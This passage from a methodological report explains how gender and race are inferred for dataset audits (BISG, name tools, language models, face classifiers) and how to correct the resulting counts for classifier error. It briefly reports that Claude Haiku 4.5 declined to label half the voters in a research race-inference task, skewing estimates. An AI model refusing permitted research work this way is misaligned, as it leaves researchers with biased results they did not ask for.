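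Lockhart and colleagues also tested four tools that infer race from names. The best tool was wrong for 14 per cent of scholars, even with partly correct answers counted as correct. It misclassified more than half of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars, but fewer than 10 per cent of White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese ones. Chinese scholars, who had some of the worst results for gender, had some of the best for race. Errors also varied with parents' education, in opposite directions for Black and Indian scholars, so a single correction for everyone would not work.

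All of these error rates concern self-identified attributes, so they matter less to a study of how editors treat authors with East Asian names.

### Race from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, adds a person's neighbourhood to the surname. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, adopted it to check lenders for discrimination, because lenders generally may not ask applicants about race except for mortgages. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the calculation:

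1. Look up the surname in a census list of 151,671 names, which gives the percentage of people with that name in each of six racial and ethnic groups. These are the starting probabilities.
2. Find the area that contains the address. For each group, calculate what fraction of its national adult population lives there.
3. Multiply each group's starting probability by that fraction.
4. Divide each product by the sum of all six, so that the results add up to 1.

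In symbols, for surname s, area g and race r:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all six groups r′. The CFPB's example is a person called Smith who lives in California.

| Group | Smiths in the group | Group's adults who live in California | Product | Probability for this Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 0.0580 | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 0.0134 | 16.61% |
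| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.0043 | 5.37% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.0029 | 3.54% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.0013 | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.0007 | 0.83% |

Knowing that someone named Smith lives in California lowers the estimated probability that they are Black, because a smaller fraction of Black adults than of White adults lives there. Knowing this also more than triples the estimated probability that they are Hispanic.

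A person's state is only a rough guide to their race, so the CFPB used small census areas called block groups where it could. In a block group where 60 per cent of adults are Black and the rest are White, the same formula gives someone called Smith a 72 per cent probability of being Black. The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are unrelated within each race. If Black people called Jones are more likely than other Black people to live in a certain neighbourhood, their probabilities will be wrong.

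### Adding up probabilities instead of assigning labels

Suppose a collection contains 100 people named Smith from California. Giving each person the most likely label counts all 100 as White. Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of 72 White people, about 17 Black and about 5 Hispanic, but doesn't show which person belongs to which group. The most likely label is the best guess for any one person, but over a whole collection the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

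The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. The table uses the CFPB's figures to compare three estimates of each group's size. One adds up the applicants' probabilities of belonging to the group, and the other two count only the applicants whose probability is at least 50 or at least 80 per cent.

| Group | Reported | Sum of probabilities | At least 50% | At least 80% |
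|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 151,832 | 158,363 | 143,432 |
| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 | 9,714 | 5,210 |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 | 10,848 | 8,314 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 | 8,832 | 7,411 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 248 | 431 | 21 | 6 |

The 80 per cent rule undercounts Hispanic applicants by a quarter and Black applicants by more than half. The 50 per cent rule does surprisingly well, and for the four largest groups it is more accurate than summing the probabilities. That is partly luck, because two errors nearly cancel. BISG starts from the general population, in which 14 per cent of adults are Hispanic, compared with 6 per cent of these applicants, so the sum overcounts minorities, while assigning labels tends to undercount them. The errors don't cancel for Native Americans, and the 50 per cent rule counts 21 Native Americans when there are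 248.

Summing probabilities has a clearer advantage when the evidence is weak. Pipal and colleagues sampled 19,998 North Carolina voters, 25 per cent of whom had reported being Black. Using surnames alone, giving each voter the most likely label produced a Black share of 5.5 per cent, while summing the probabilities produced 15.1 per cent. Adding small census areas brought both estimates to between 22 and 23 per cent. With pyethnicity, a neural network that reads full names, the labels gave 22.2 per cent and the sum 24.7 per cent. The sum is therefore the safer default, and *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) likewise advises against classifying each person.

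For the sum to be right on average, the probabilities must be calibrated. For example, 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent probability of being Black must actually be Black. Calibration fails when the collection's make-up differs from that of the census population, as it did for the mortgage applicants, or when the census data are incomplete. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files leave out many of their rarer names. The CFPB had to drop 12 per cent of its original sample, almost entirely because the surnames weren't on the list.

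Summing is much less reliable for comparing groups' outcomes, such as loan approvals or the topics that authors write about. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, proved that weighting each person's outcome by the probabilities gives the right gap if people with the same name and address have the same average outcome whatever their race, but often they don't. In the North Carolina sample, 73.3 per cent of Black voters and 20.4 per cent of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Weighting underestimated the gap by 58 to 81 per cent, compared with 36 to 65 per cent for assigned labels. A Black voter named Smith counts mostly towards the White average, which brings the two averages closer together.

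*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) introduces a correction called BIRDiE, which estimates race and outcome together. For example, if someone named Smith is a registered Democrat, the estimated probability that they are Black goes up. The correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. Pipal and colleagues found that its main version came within 3 points of the true gap.

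### Newer versions and official use

Most refinements of BISG add information. In the North Carolina test, surnames alone gave the right race for 63.5 per cent of voters. Adding counties raised this to 70.7 per cent, and adding smaller census areas raised it to 74.1. Accuracy rose most for Black voters, from 17 to 63 per cent. A version called fBISG allows for errors in the census counts and uses first and middle names. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) cites a benchmark of local elected officials in which fBISG was right 85.4 per cent of the time, compared with 84.5 for ordinary BISG.

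*An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) uses voter files to measure which surnames are common in which places, so it doesn't have to assume that surname and location are unrelated within a race. Chasalow (2026), in *ℓBISG*, replaces the census surname table with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. The method can then be used for countries and ethnic groups without such a table.

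The CFPB now has less use for BISG. The method had supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, according to Chen and colleagues. But in April 2026 the bureau published a rule that removes unintended discrimination, or "disparate impact", from its enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Lenders still have reasons to estimate race, because the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged (KPMG, 2026). Voting researchers also depend on BISG, because most states don't record voters' race. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) used it for that reason to study Los Angeles.

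### Language models on the same task

A language model can use first names and needs no census table. Dasanaike gave six models the names and counties of 10,000 voters from each of Florida and North Carolina, with four races in equal numbers. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled about 84 per cent of voters correctly in both states, compared with 68 to 69 per cent for BISG using counties. Pipal and colleagues tested other models against stronger conventional tools in North Carolina. The table shows the percentage of each group labelled correctly in North Carolina. For the three tools that Pipal and colleagues tested, a missing label counts as an error.

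| Group | BISG with counties (Dasanaike) | Gemini 3 Flash (Dasanaike) | pyethnicity (Pipal and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Pipal and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (Pipal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 85.0% | 84.4% | 87.7% | 81.4% | 30.5% |
| Black | 53.1% | 80.0% | 64.1% | 44.4% | 16.8% |
| Hispanic | 77.0% | 84.9% | 84.8% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
| Asian | 60.5% | 84.5% | 76.5% | 75.8% | 62.8% |

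BISG with counties did about equally well on both samples, so they seem comparable and probably don't explain the large gap between the two Gemini versions on Black voters. The newer model may be better, but the instructions also differed. Pipal and colleagues allowed the answer "Unknown" and told the models that they were classifying academic authors, which may have tilted guesses towards White. North Carolina's public voter file may also have been in the models' training data. This is less likely for Florida's file, which people have to request, and Gemini 3 Flash did just as well in Florida.

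Haiku labelled only half of the voters and was right for 89 per cent of those. It left out 75 per cent of Black voters and 18 per cent of Hispanic voters, so its labels put the Black share of the whole sample at 9.7 per cent instead of 25 per cent. Pyethnicity was right for 90 per cent of the voters Haiku labelled, so Haiku had mostly skipped the hard names. Pressing Haiku for answers didn't help much. In a trial with 200 voters, a reworded request raised the share it labelled from 50 to 82 per cent, but accuracy fell from 80 to 61 per cent.

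Language models may have an advantage over BISG in rich neighbourhoods. Dasanaike found that BISG mislabelled about 40 per cent of Black voters in the poorest areas of North Carolina and over 65 per cent in the richest, probably because it treats living in a mostly White neighbourhood as evidence that a person is White. Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear trend between poor and rich areas, though the result was close to statistical significance (p = 0.06).

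Researchers who don't want to send names to a company can run a small open model. Pipal and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 7B on a laptop at four to five names a second, so a million names would take two to three days. The model gave the right race for 70 per cent of voters, about the same as BISG with counties.

### Dialect in tweets

Twitter users often go by invented names, so Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, used location and wording instead. They matched tweets to census block groups and noted the percentages of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in each. They then averaged these percentages over all of a user's tweets to get four numbers that describe the places where that person tweets.

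They then trained a model with four vocabularies, one for each group, in which every word has a probability. The model represents each tweet as a mixture of the four and is built on the assumption that an author's mixture tends to resemble the make-up of their neighbourhoods. If a spelling appears mainly in tweets from Black neighbourhoods, training raises its probability in the African-American vocabulary. The trained model can estimate what fraction of a tweet's words came from each vocabulary.

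The African-American vocabulary matched features that linguists had already described in African-American English. This is good evidence that the model detects the dialect, but not that it detects the writers' race, which nobody had recorded. Many Black people don't write in the dialect, or do so only among friends, and some people who aren't Black use it. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) explain in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* that a tweet without any distinctive words can also score highly because of the neighbourhood figures alone.

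The share of tweets in a dialect also depends on their subject. Suppose Black authors wrote 20 per cent of a collection and used the dialect in half of their tweets, while everyone else used it in 5 per cent. The dialect share would be 14 per cent. If the same people were tweeting about job applications, and the rates fell to 10 and 1 per cent, the share would be 2.8 per cent. Keswani and Celis later used dialect-labelled tweets to test their control-set method. Results of that kind describe the language in a collection, not the race of the people who wrote it.

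## How a classifier's errors distort the audit

In the dialect example, Black authors wrote 20 per cent of the tweets, but the dialect share was 14 per cent in one setting and 2.8 per cent in the other. With any attribute classifier, the measured share likewise depends on the true share and on two error rates, so anyone who knows the error rates can calculate the true share from the measured one.

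### The misclassification equation

Let p be the true share of women in a collection and q the share that a classifier reports. Its sensitivity, s, is the fraction of women whom it labels as women. Its false-positive rate, f, is the fraction of everyone else whom it labels as women by mistake. Women make up a share p of the collection, so correct "woman" labels make up s × p. Everyone else makes up 1 − p, so mistaken "woman" labels make up f × (1 − p). The reported share is the sum of the two:

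q = s p + f(1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = f + (s − f)p, and therefore:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate is negative, and so meaningless, when q is smaller than f. In an audit, a negative estimate usually means that the classifier's false positive rate is lower on this collection than in the test that measured f. The formula also fails when s equals f, because the classifier then labels women and men "woman" at the same rate, so its labels carry no information about gender.

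The direction of the error depends on the true share of women. If a classifier labels 90 per cent of women as women (s = 0.90) and 5 per cent of men as women (f = 0.05), a collection with 50 per cent women appears to have 47.5 per cent, and one with 10 per cent appears to have 13.5 per cent. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when the true share is one third. In a collection with 1 per cent women, the classifier labels 95 per cent of people correctly, but the estimated share of women is 5.9 per cent, almost six times the true share.

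More data does not remove this error. If half the people in a collection are women, the same classifier's estimate is 47.5 per cent, with a sampling margin of ±1 point for 10,000 people and ±0.1 points for a million, and neither range includes the true share.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) published the best-known measurements of unequal error rates in *Gender Shades*. In April and May 2017 they tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. People with lighter skin made up 80 and 86 per cent of the two existing face datasets they examined, so they built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It contains official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. Three annotators labelled gender from names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance.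 "Darker" in the table means Fitzpatrick types IV to VI. The last column applies the misclassification equation to the benchmark, where the true share of women is 44.6 per cent.

| Classifier | Errors, darker-skinned women | Errors, darker-skinned men | Errors, lighter-skinned women | Errors, lighter-skinned men | Share of women it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 41.3% |
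| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 35.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 38.6% |

IBM's classifier made the most mistakes overall, but Face++ would give the least accurate count of women. IBM's classifier labelled some men as women, which partly makes up for the women it labelled as men. Face++ mislabelled almost no men, so almost nothing would offset the women it missed.

The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the parliamentary portraits are good and show both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still 24 to 36 per cent, compared with at most 1.6 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The researchers suggest that skin colour may not be the whole cause, since it may go along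 with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

These figures describe products from 2017. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. Repeating the test on today's classifiers is difficult. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the group no longer distributes the portraits because European privacy law now protects many of them. It released the classifiers' original outputs instead.

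### Two corrected shares for ImageNet

Dulhanty and Wong (2019), in *Auditing ImageNet*, wanted to know who appears in ImageNet because many vision models start from a network trained on it. They considered crowd annotation too expensive at that scale, so they used models instead. Dulhanty and Wong detected faces with FaceBoxes and kept those with a confidence score of at least 0.9. One DEX model then estimated each person's apparent age, and another gave a gender score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the dividing line.

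They ran these models on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet's 1,000-class subset and on 1.18 million images from its "person" category. In the subset, 41.62 per cent of faces were labelled female and 1.71 per cent were labelled as over 60. The largest group was males aged 15 to 29, at 27.11 per cent. In the "person" category, 31.11 per cent of faces were labelled female. The classes in the subset with the highest shares of faces labelled male included several kinds of fish, presumably because anglers pose with their catch.

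Dulhanty and Wong also tested the gender model on two sets of labelled faces. On APPA-REAL, a dataset made for estimating age, it was right for 88.04 per cent of women and 94.15 per cent of men, and it did worst on children. On the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, it was right for every man but only 83.57 per cent of women. Its accuracy for women fell from 98 per cent for the lightest skin type to 63 per cent for the darkest. Dulhanty and Wong acknowledged that the ImageNet labels would be biased and published them as a baseline for a fairer model.

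They did not correct the shares, but their error rates make a correction possible. On APPA-REAL, s is 0.8804 and f is 1 − 0.9415, or 0.0585. For the 1,000-class subset, this gives:

p = (0.4162 − 0.0585) / (0.8804 − 0.0585) = 0.435

On the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, s is 0.8357 and f is 0, so:

p = 0.4162 / 0.8357 = 0.498

The table adds the same calculation for the "person" category. The corrected figures are new calculations, not results that Dulhanty and Wong reported.

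| Source of the error rates | Women in the 1,000-class subset | Women in the "person" category |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.6% | 31.1% |
| APPA-REAL | 43.5% | 30.7% |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | 49.8% | 37.2% |

The subset has a clear male majority with one test set but is almost evenly split with the other. Which result is closer to the truth depends on which test set is more like ImageNet, and neither is a close match. The parliamentary portraits show adults facing the camera in fairly steady light, whereas ImageNet's pictures come from search engines and Flickr. The model probably mistook some men for women in the ImageNet pictures.

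The benchmark also has an unusual mix of skin tones. Almost half its women have darker skin, and the model recognised 69 per cent of them, against about 97 per cent of lighter-skinned women. In Adience, the face dataset used earlier to test CLIP, about one woman in seven has darker skin. If ImageNet had that mix, s would be about 0.93 and the corrected share 44.8 per cent, still assuming no mislabelled men. The true share is therefore probably closer to 43.5 than to 49.8 per cent, but this depends on guesses about ImageNet's contents.

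A second classifier, InsightFace, adds to the doubt because it reported 27 per cent women in Prabhu and Birhane's audit of nearly the same photographs. If the true share were 43.5 per cent, InsightFace would have had to label at least 38 per cent of the women as men, unless the two detectors had found very different people. Measuring error rates on a sample of ImageNet's own faces would resolve the doubt far better than using rates from another dataset.

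### Groups that shrink or disappear

Audits often look for a group that seems to be missing, such as darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women and darker-skinned men might each make up 10 per cent of a collection. If the classifier recognises 69 per cent of the women, labels the rest as darker-skinned men and makes no other errors, the audit reports the women as 6.9 per cent of the collection and the men as 13.1 per cent, almost twice the women's share. The researcher would conclude that the collection favours darker-skinned men, although the two groups are the same size.

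A classifier that recognises 69 per cent of this group and labels 98 per cent of everyone else correctly is 95 per cent accurate overall. The researcher could detect the problem only by calculating separate error rates for each group.

False positives distort the estimate more when a group is very small. Dulhanty and Wong found 1.71 per cent of faces to be over 60, but the age model was off by an average of 8.4 years for people of that age in APPA-REAL. If the model recognised half of the people over 60 and made no false positives, the true share would be 3.4 per cent. If it also placed 1 per cent of younger people over 60, raising f from 0 to 1 per cent, the true share would be 1.4 per cent, less than half the first estimate.

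Non-binary people are an extreme case. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019), the Colorado study of Instagram pictures, tested services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 350 clear photographs of a single face for each of seven gender hashtags. On average, the services were right for 98.3 per cent of the pictures tagged #woman, 97.6 per cent of those tagged #man, 87.3 per cent of those tagged #transwoman and 70.5 per cent of those tagged #transman. Amazon's service did worst on trans men, at 61.7 per cent.

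For the three remaining hashtags, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender, Scheuerman and colleagues set the accuracy at zero without running a test. The classifier has no label for these groups, so s, f and the reported share are all zero, whatever the true share is. The correction would then divide zero by zero. Non-binary people still affect the totals, because the classifier counts each of them as a woman or a man.

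Some of the trans men in the study were misread partly because of cues other than their faces. Microsoft's image-labelling service, for example, labelled a trans man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick "woman". A stranger might have guessed the same, so the error rate would probably be lower if measured against perceived gender than against self-identified gender. Researchers can convert one rate into the other only if somebody has measured how the two relate in a similar population.

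Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that some audits with inferred gender are useful despite these failures. They treat whether a prediction deserves any authority over a person as a separate question from whether a set of predictions measures something well. They argue that predicted gender can give a valid estimate of discrimination against women as a group, even though it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. It cannot capture the discrimination that transgender and non-binary people face. They would allow the use of predicted gender only when no other reasonable method is available, the benefits are real and the researcher keeps harm to a minimum.

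This position is reasonable for an overall count, where a researcher can measure and correct the errors. It is weaker for a count of transgender people, because better error rates would not help if the classifier has no label for them.

### Comparing two collections

A common hope is that a biased classifier can still compare two collections fairly, since it makes the same mistakes in both. Writing the equation for each collection and subtracting gives:

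q₁ − q₂ = (s − f)(p₁ − p₂)

The false positives cancel, but the gap shrinks by the factor s − f. With the APPA-REAL error rates, this factor is 0.82, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 16.4. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper about AI-designed drugs, derives the same formula and warns that such errors can make a real difference look small enough to dismiss. If a company promised to keep the difference between two datasets under 5 points, a true gap of 6 points would appear as 4.9 and pass the audit.

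If a classifier has the same error rates in two parts of a dataset, the choice of test set affects the corrected gap between them much less than the corrected share in either part. The reported gap in the share of women between ImageNet's two parts is 10.5 points. Correcting it with APPA-REAL's error rates gives 12.8 points, and with the parliamentary rates 12.6. Switching between these test sets changes the corrected share of women in either part by more than 6 points.

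That agreement disappears if the parts have different error rates. If APPA-REAL's rates apply to the 1,000-class subset and the parliamentary rates to the "person" category, the gap is 6.3 points. Swapping the two sets of rates makes the gap 19.1 points.

A classifier's errors can even reverse which of two groups appears to have the higher proportion of women. Buolamwini and Gebru included Rwanda in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark because it had the highest proportion of women in any parliament. Women are 60 per cent of the benchmark's members from Rwanda, all of whom have darker skin, and 48 per cent of those from Iceland, all of whom have lighter skin. Dulhanty and Wong's gender model correctly classified 69 per cent of the benchmark's darker-skinned women and about 97 per cent of its lighter-skinned women. At those rates, it would classify about 41 per cent of the Rwandan members and 46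 per cent of the Icelandic members as women.

Similar problems can affect comparisons between image generators. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) used four versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. DeepFace, a free face-analysis tool, labelled 76.4 per cent of the pictures male. Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large error in one direction could explain such a majority.

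Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found errors of that kind in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. They generated faces from prompts that specified gender and race, cropped the images to the face, and checked whether classifiers recovered the specified gender. For plain prompts such as "front photo of a Black woman", DeepFace correctly classified the gender of 51.1 per cent of the women and 99.6 per cent of the men generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. For version 3.5, the figures were 76.5 and 100 per cent.

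At these error rates, if women made up 40 per cent of the pictures from each version, DeepFace would classify 79 per cent of the pictures from version 2.1 as male and 69 per cent of those from version 3. Gupta and Brown reported 77.3 per cent for version 2.1 and 70.1 per cent for version 3, and concluded that the newer version was less biased. The difference might instead have arisen because DeepFace recognised women better in the newer pictures.

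Their own check limits how much this explanation can account for. One of them labelled 50 of the pictures by hand and disagreed with DeepFace on two, fewer than the roughly five to ten disagreements that the error rates from Doh and colleagues would suggest. Two errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent. Even if the rate were that high and every error were a woman labelled as a man, women would make up only 37 per cent of the pictures. So the male majority is probably real, but 50 pictures are too few to confirm a 7-point difference between versions.

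### Circular associations

Error rates can also differ between settings within one collection. This is particularly harmful when the audit measures the relationship between gender and setting, because the classifier may have used the setting to infer gender.

An audit might cover pictures from hospitals and building sites, with equal numbers of women and men in each. In both places, 60 per cent of people have a visible face, and the classifier labels them all correctly. It judges the other 40 per cent by their clothes, labelling everyone in a nurse's uniform a woman and everyone in a hard hat a man. The audit would then report 70 per cent women in the hospitals, where s is 1 and f is 0.4, and 30 per cent on the building sites, where s is 0.6 and f is 0. The classifier's errors account for the whole 40-point gap. The LAION-400M classifier used clothing in much this way when most of a person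 was hidden.

Cropping the picture to the face removes the uniform, but other cues, such as expression, remain. Doh and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate faces of "happy" and "unhappy" people. DeepFace labelled 68.7 per cent of the happy women as women, but only 11.3 per cent of the unhappy ones. It labelled at least 98.5 per cent of men correctly in every condition. If an auditor used DeepFace to test whether women look happier than men in a collection with equal numbers of each, half of them happy in both groups, the results would show a false difference. Ignoring the few mislabelled men, 86 per cent of the people labelled as women would be happy, compared with 41 per cent of those labelled as men.

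These pictures exaggerate the problem, because the generator drew unhappiness almost as a caricature. It may also have given ambiguous faces to some of the women it was asked to draw, and Doh and colleagues would have counted the resulting mistakes as the classifier's. But even a much smaller effect would matter in an audit of smiling, age or make-up.

In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) object that two earlier audits of image generators inferred gender from the picture, which "conflates who is shown with how". They instead specify the gender in the prompt, then have a vision-language model describe each person's posture, gaze and activity, requiring it to call everyone "the person". They found that generators tended to show men doing the work and women posing for the camera.

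Nobody specified the gender of the people in scraped photographs, so an auditor can only approximate this method. One labeller could judge gender from the face alone while another records the clothing and setting with the face hidden, so that a uniform can't influence both labels. This doesn't work for people whose faces aren't visible, and dropping them could bias the result if women's and men's faces are hidden at different rates in different jobs.

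### Which gaps have closed

Gender classifiers no longer typically show the large gaps of 2017 on clear faces. The table compares women and men in recent tests. The Casual Conversations results come from Elobaid and cover 120 people in each group. The generated faces are the plain Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces from the study by Doh and colleagues.

| Classifier | Test | Women correct | Men correct |
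|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Casual Conversations, first dataset | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Casual Conversations, second dataset | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 3n | Casual Conversations, first dataset | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | Casual Conversations, first dataset | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| FairFace | Generated faces | 99.8% | 100% |
| InsightFace | Generated faces | 83.0% | 89.8% |
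| DeepFace | Generated faces | 76.5% | 100% |

In a collection with equal numbers of women and men, the error in the reported share of women is half the gap in accuracy between the two groups. Gemini's 5-point gap on the first dataset would lower the reported share by 2.5 points, and DeepFace's gap would lower it by almost 12. Gemini's gap has a sampling margin of about ±4.5 points and is reversed on the second dataset, so there is little reason to think the model generally does worse on women.

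Other recent tests show small gaps that vary in direction. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* compared accuracy for women and men on tightly cropped FairFace photographs. LLaVA-1.5 was 2.7 points less accurate on women than on men, while Qwen2.5-VL was 3.2 points more accurate on women. Diffusion models, a newer type that refines a whole answer in several steps instead of writing it word by word, had much larger and less stable gaps. A newer design can therefore bring back a problem that older models had mostly overcome.

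DeepFace looks much better in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, which reports 92.7 per cent accuracy for gender on 1,832 generated faces, compared with over 99 per cent for FairFace and CLIP. Accuracy could still differ considerably between women and men. If half the faces were women and all the errors fell on them, DeepFace would have classified 85 per cent of the women correctly. Even that would be better than its result in the tests by Doh and colleagues, which suggests that the type of picture makes a large difference.

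InsightFace and DeepFace still performed worst on Black women in the tests. On plain faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, each recognised only 58.5 per cent of them, while FairFace recognised at least 95.5 per cent of women in every racial group. InsightFace and DeepFace are free and widely used, so a new audit can easily repeat the mistakes of 2017. It is less certain how well newer vision-language models perform on darker-skinned women, because Elobaid reports accuracy by gender and by skin tone but not for the two combined.

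Accuracy gaps are much larger for skin tone labels than for gender labels. In the first Casual Conversations dataset, Elobaid found that Gemini was right to within one Fitzpatrick type for 96 per cent of people with type V skin and 84 per cent of those with type VI. Phi-4 was right for nobody in either group, and Qwen for at most 5 per cent. A third of the people tested had one of these two types, the darkest on the scale, but Qwen assigned them to less than 1 per cent of people. An audit that used Qwen would find almost nobody with dark skin, even in a collection where many people have it.

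Age labels also remain poor for older people. Gemini estimated age to within five years for 40 per cent of those aged 70 or over in the same dataset, and none of the three open models did so for more than 32 per cent. Most of the errors underestimate older people's ages, so a reported shortage of over-70s may be caused by the model.

Recent evidence on transgender people is scarcer. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) still relies on the 2019 results from Scheuerman and colleagues, and good results for women and men in general can't show whether accuracy for trans men has improved.

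### People the detector misses

So far, p has been the share of women among the people whom the classifier labels. If the detector finds women and men at different rates, p differs from the share in the collection. Let d_w be the fraction of women whom the detector finds and d_m the fraction of men. The share of women among the detected people is then:

p′ = d_w p / (d_w p + d_m(1 − p))

If half the people are women and the detector finds 90 per cent of the women but 95 per cent of the men, then p′, the share of women among the people detected, is 48.6 per cent. The misclassification formula would then give 48.6 per cent instead of the true 50, however accurately the researcher had measured s and f.

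Dulhanty and Wong checked their face detector on 1,000 photographs that one of them had labelled by hand. Average precision, which penalises both missed faces and false detections, was 99.7 per cent for women and 99.5 per cent for men, and lowest for boys under 15, at 93.8 per cent. Detection errors probably had little effect on the share of women, but the check did not cover skin tone, and ImageNet contains many pictures that are harder for a detector than ordinary photographs of faces.

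False detections can distort the count too, because a box around something other than a face still gets a gender label. In the ImageNet audit, 88 per cent of the faces detected in the golden retriever class were labelled female. Many may be the owners' faces, but some could be the dogs', given how many more false detections Prabhu and Birhane attributed to that audit's software. If one box in ten contained a dog and the classifier labelled 80 per cent of the dogs as women, it would raise the measured share of women from a true 40 per cent to 44 per cent.

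Gupta and Brown's audit has a less obvious version of this problem. They ran DeepFace with a setting that makes it analyse the whole picture when it can't find a face. They report that faces were detected in all 8,100 images, but with that setting, even a firefighter seen from behind gets a gender label.

Detectors can also affect who enters a collection. Buolamwini and Gebru note that the makers of MegaFace used a detector to select its million photographs, so any group that the detector tended to miss is rarer in the result. An audit could measure MegaFace's make-up correctly and still reveal little about the photographs it came from. For an existing collection, the researcher can estimate the detection rates by having people mark everyone in a random sample of whole pictures, since checking only the detector's boxes would leave out the people it missed.

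## Correcting a model's counts with a small labelled sample

A classifier can label every photograph in a collection, but it makes systematic mistakes. A modest random sample of human labels avoids those mistakes but leaves a wide margin of error. Researchers can combine the two in two main ways. They can measure the classifier's error rates and use them to estimate the true share from its count. Or they can measure how far its count is off in a random sample labelled by people, and correct the full count accordingly. The first method can reuse error rates from another collection, but only if the classifier makes the same mistakes in both. The second requires a random sample from the collection itself but no assumption about the classifier.

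### Working backwards from the error rates

The first correction is the misclassification equation, p = (q − f)/(s − f). Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested it on computer-generated faces. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to label about 9,000 faces from each of two image generators. The workers labelled 64.2 per cent of the faces from one generator, StyleGAN2, as women. A classifier that was right for 94.7 per cent of women and 98.3 per cent of men reported 61.0 per cent, which the equation corrected to 63.8. A weaker classifier, right for 80.1 per cent of women and 91.9 per cent of men, reported 53.2 per cent, which the equation corrected to 63.6.

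The error rates came from real photographs, but they carried over well to the generated faces, probably because StyleGAN2 had learned to imitate celebrity portraits. But Teo and colleagues treated the error rates as exactly known, so their 95 per cent intervals were too narrow. Three of the eight intervals for gender, averaged over five runs, did not contain the share based on the workers' labels.

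A better interval also allows for uncertainty in s and f. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive one for language models that grade other models' answers, and the same mathematics applies to an audit. If n random labels from a very large collection supply the error rates, the standard error of the corrected share is:

√( [p s(1 − s) + (1 − p) f(1 − f)] / n ) / (s − f)

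Because the correction divides by s − f, it becomes imprecise when s and f are close. With 1,000 labels split equally between women and men, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 give a margin of error of ±2.3 percentage points. With s = 0.6 and f = 0.4, the margin is ±15 points, almost five times as wide as the margin from the 1,000 human labels alone.

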